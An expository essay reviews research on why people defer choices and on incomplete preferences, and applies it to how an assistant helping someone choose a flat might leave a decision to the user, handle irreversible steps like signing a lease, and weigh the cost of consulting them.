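Tversky and Shafir argued in *Choice under Conflict* (1992) that people defer more often when a choice creates conflict. In one of their problems, which Dhar describes in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997), more people preferred to wait when they saw two apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus than when they saw only the first. Adding the second apartment seemed to make some people who were ready to rent prefer to wait, which would not happen if people simply took the most valuable option.

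Dhar suspected that people decline to choose because the options are close in overall appeal, not because of how much they have to trade off. In seven studies, he asked students to imagine buying products or making other everyday choices, and let them decline to choose.

| Change to the choice | Share who deferred |
|---|---|
| Adding a second option as attractive as the first | Up 11 points |
| Adding a clearly worse option | Down 14 points |
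| Rating how each feature affects the choice | Up 17 points |
| Allowing people to take both options | Down 21 points |
| Putting a price on features beforehand | Down 15 points |

It made no significant difference whether the two attractive products differed on two features or four. When 30 students thought aloud, those who put off choosing between two attractive options made an average of 2.6 favourable remarks about one and 2.4 about the other, while those who chose made 2.6 about the option they took and 1.4 about the one they left.

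However, the effect of adding options may not be real. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications, with 26,703 participants in all, that cast doubt on Tversky and Shafir's findings and related ones. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that showing a user two good flats instead of one will make them put off choosing.

Dhar's results on rating and pricing features come from changing the task while keeping the options the same, and each rests on 190 students. If they hold up, they matter for how an assistant hands a choice back to the user. Going through a table feature by feature could leave the user less ready to decide, because it draws attention to what is good about each flat. When the options were a pair of flats, the share of people who deferred the choice rose from 60% to 70%, although that difference alone was not statistically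 significant. Asking the user for prices might get a decision sooner. Prices tend to give money extra weight, but in all four product categories Dhar studied, both options gained buyers after people had practised pricing.

People may also defer a decision just because it is important. In seven experiments, *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) found that people put off important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting gave them no extra flexibility, and even when it cost money and brought no material benefit. This did not happen when one option was clearly best. A flat-hunter who says "let me think about it" may be responding to the decision's importance, so the assistant can't take the request as evidence that thinking will help.

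### Indecision or indifference?

A user who doesn't choose may also be indifferent. Dhar separates indifference, where a person does not mind which option they get, from indecision, where they are not ready to commit. Charging for delay helps distinguish the two, because an indifferent person gains nothing by paying to wait. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone choices involving lotteries at a small cost. Enough did so that the researchers concluded preferences were significantly incomplete.

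Costa-Gomes and colleagues used five real headset models that cost about the same but differed in brand and features. Participants saw all 26 possible sets of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset each time, while the other could select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each person made a final choice from one of the sets, drawn at random, and one in four received the headset they chose.

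In the second of two experiments, participants began with £8. Winners lost 50p if they had deferred on the drawn set and £6 if they switched from an earlier choice. The researchers compare this to a shop with a restrictive returns policy. Nobody received new information before the final choice, so the 50p paid only for more time and a way to avoid the £6 penalty.

The choices people made were generally more consistent when they could defer. Those who sometimes deferred also scored higher on an indecisiveness questionnaire. Some of the gain in consistency may come from leaving out the hardest comparisons, as one would expect if people defer when they have no ranking. The greater consistency doesn't show that people who deferred ended up with a headset they liked better.

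Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the results of deferral experiments could have other explanations, including unstable preferences, a liking for flexibility and the effort of learning. They avoided delay by having participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, participants gave the chance of winning the same prize that they considered equally good, as either a single figure or a range. Participants could also choose between the bets at random.

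Even very general models of complete preferences can't explain why someone would answer "45% to 55%" for both bets and then toss a coin between them. Many participants' choices fitted standard expected utility, but those that didn't often followed this pattern. This is better evidence that people are sometimes unable to rank options. But the participants all wanted the prize and were unsure only about the shapes, so the result concerns uncertain beliefs, not conflicting goals.

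An assistant can adapt a simpler test from *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), in which people can select every option they find equally good and receive one of them at random, at no cost. The assistant could likewise offer the flat-hunter separate replies for "either is fine, pick one" and "I don't know yet", since only the second is a reason to wait.

Whether to leave the choice open also depends on why the user is undecided. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) distinguishes several causes of indecision: the options hardly differ, neither is good enough, or each has both good and bad attributes. If a user choosing between two flats finds both unacceptable, the assistant should look for a third instead of giving them another week to compare the two.

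### A firmer preference or only a later one?

Time alone may do little to settle a preference. The headset experiments found some evidence that people who had to choose every time became more consistent as they went along, without learning anything new about the products. Costa-Gomes and colleagues attribute this to introspection, but these people were working through choices, which someone who defers avoids. Dhar's students also became more willing to choose after a few minutes of pricing features, rather than after a wait.

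A pause can still help if the first answer was a passing reaction. When students chose between imaginary jobs, their tastes shifted, but the shifts mostly faded within a week. However, an answer given a week later isn't necessarily more stable.

The assistant could check whether the delay helped by asking both kinds of question again on Thursday. If the user's choice and stated sum conflicted on Monday but now favour the same flat, the delay may have helped, although the user could also be remembering Monday's answers and trying to be consistent. If the answers still conflict, the assistant has no more reason to trust Thursday's than Monday's. If it asks only one question each time, a change from A to B could mean that the user learned something, formed a new preference when asked, or switched by chance.

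Leaving the choice open is more useful if the user does something relevant to it in the meantime. For example, they could take the train from flat B at eight in the morning and come home on it at six. If they then change their mind, there is a reason for it other than how the assistant asked. If the assistant only repeats the four numbers they have already seen, they have no new experience to draw on and may return the next day with the same two conflicting answers.

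### When a system should defer

Engineers have studied the related problem of whether a system should answer or pass a case to someone else. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In the oldest version, Chow's rule, the penalty is a fixed λ for declining to answer and 1 for a wrong answer, so the system should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − λ. If λ is 0.2, it must be at least 80% confident.

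Learning to defer adds the person who receives the case. The system tries to minimise

E[(1 − r(x)) ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x)(ℓ(m(x), y) + c)].

Here x is the case, y is the correct answer, f(x) is the system's answer and m(x) is the expert's. The function ℓ gives the loss from an error, c is the penalty for consulting the expert, and r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers.

An assistant should leave a choice to the user when the user's expected loss from a wrong choice, plus the cost of consulting them, is lower than the assistant's own expected loss. Suppose renting flat A without asking carries an expected loss of €600, while consulting the user would reduce that loss to €100 and take €20 worth of their time. The assistant should consult them. But if the expected loss on an electricity tariff is €60 when the assistant chooses and €90 when the user does, the assistant should choose,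 however unsure it is.

When an agent acts in several steps, it also matters when it consults the user. An irreversible step rules out some ways of continuing the task, so asking is most useful before the agent commits and may become less useful as side effects accumulate. For example, an assistant that asks about the tradeoff before giving notice on the user's current home can still act on any answer, including "neither". Once it has given notice, the user has to move somewhere, and once it has signed for A, a preference for B mostly leads to regret.

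The chance of having picked the wrong flat could be one half at each of these points. Lin and colleagues therefore stress that a system deciding when to intervene has to estimate both the risk of failure and how much an intervention would still change the outcome.

Their own tests give another reason for caution about confidence thresholds. Across four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. A blunter safeguard is to bar the assistant from whole classes of irreversible action. It could write to landlords and arrange viewings but not sign a lease, however confident it was.

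Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose that a system should first work out what kind of conflict it faces. Some goals are preferences, which it may weigh against each other, and others are constraints, which no gain elsewhere can offset. The system discards every action that breaks a constraint and picks the best of the rest. If no action is left, or it can't tell which constraints apply, it should ask, seek confirmation or escalate to a person. Zhou and colleagues also recommend taking reversible steps by default and clearly separating planning an action from carrying it out.

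For the flat-hunter, rent and commuting time are preferences, step-free access for a wheelchair is a constraint, and signing a lease requires confirmation. Sorting them this way would prevent an assistant from giving up step-free access for a lower rent. But it doesn't determine how much weight to give rent, and it can be unclear which category something belongs in. For example, the user might drop a €1,200 limit on seeing flat A, even though the limit sounds like a constraint. Zhou and colleagues report no experiments on their proposal, and they acknowledge that drawing constraints too broadly would make systems needlessly cautious.

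### When nobody holds the answer yet

The learning-to-defer objective requires a correct answer y, against which it measures both the system's errors and the expert's. Assuming such an answer exists makes sense for a scan that a radiologist can read better than a program. Zhou and colleagues make a similar assumption when they decide whether a single score is adequate by comparing its ranking of actions with a human or institutional judgement. If the flat-hunter hasn't formed a view, there is no such judgement to compare with.

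If y is defined as whatever the user says when asked, then whether renting A counts as an error depends on which question the assistant would have asked. The assistant therefore can't use the objective to work out how much error it would avoid by deferring. Under this definition, consulting the user looks ideal whenever it takes little effort, because their answer is correct by definition.

Deferring may still be right for a different reason. The user has authority over where they live and will bear the consequences, even if they know no more than the assistant about what half an hour is worth to them. *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* describes being unsure what to choose as an "intrinsic" reason to defer, because it concerns only the person's attitude to the options and not anyone else's better judgement.

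The assistant can still estimate the cost of undoing a step. If leaving flat A early costs two months' rent, the user pays €2,800 however much they turn out to care about rent.

### Bookings and treatments

An assistant may need to treat similar choices differently if one costs more to undo. Suppose the user needs a hotel for a week of viewings, and a room is €400 non-refundable or €460 with free cancellation. The refundable room is cheaper on average if the chance of cancelling is above 13%, and the assistant can estimate that chance without knowing how the user values commuting. If flat A's landlord will hold it free of charge until Friday, the assistant can accept, provided it tells the user about the deadline. The hold slightly favours flat A, because people tend to keep an option that someone has already picked out for them. Holding both flats would be better, if the landlords allow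 it.

Now suppose that the landlord wants €1,400 and won't return it. Even if the user finds out that half an hour is worth only €300 a month to them, flat B would leave them just €100 a month better off, or €1,200 over the year, which is less than the €1,400 they would lose by switching. Once the payment is made, the user therefore does better to stay in flat A under both tastes, although the assistant may have paid only to keep that flat available. Staying there doesn't show that the user preferred it.

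A medical decision may have no option like the refundable room. A patient choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer can't undo the operation, and postponing the choice carries risks that depend on the disease. Some treatments allow a reversible step, such as a drug that the patient can stop taking, but a patient can rarely try each outcome before committing to one.

The doctor also has to hand the choice back, because treatment requires the patient's consent. Yet Dhar cites a finding by Janis and Mann that patients tend to stop deliberating quickly, without seeking another opinion, when a recommendation comes from a dominant source. Other patients may ask for time because the choice is distressing. The doctor can find out how long it is safe to wait, and whether the patient could use that time to talk to people who have lived with each treatment.
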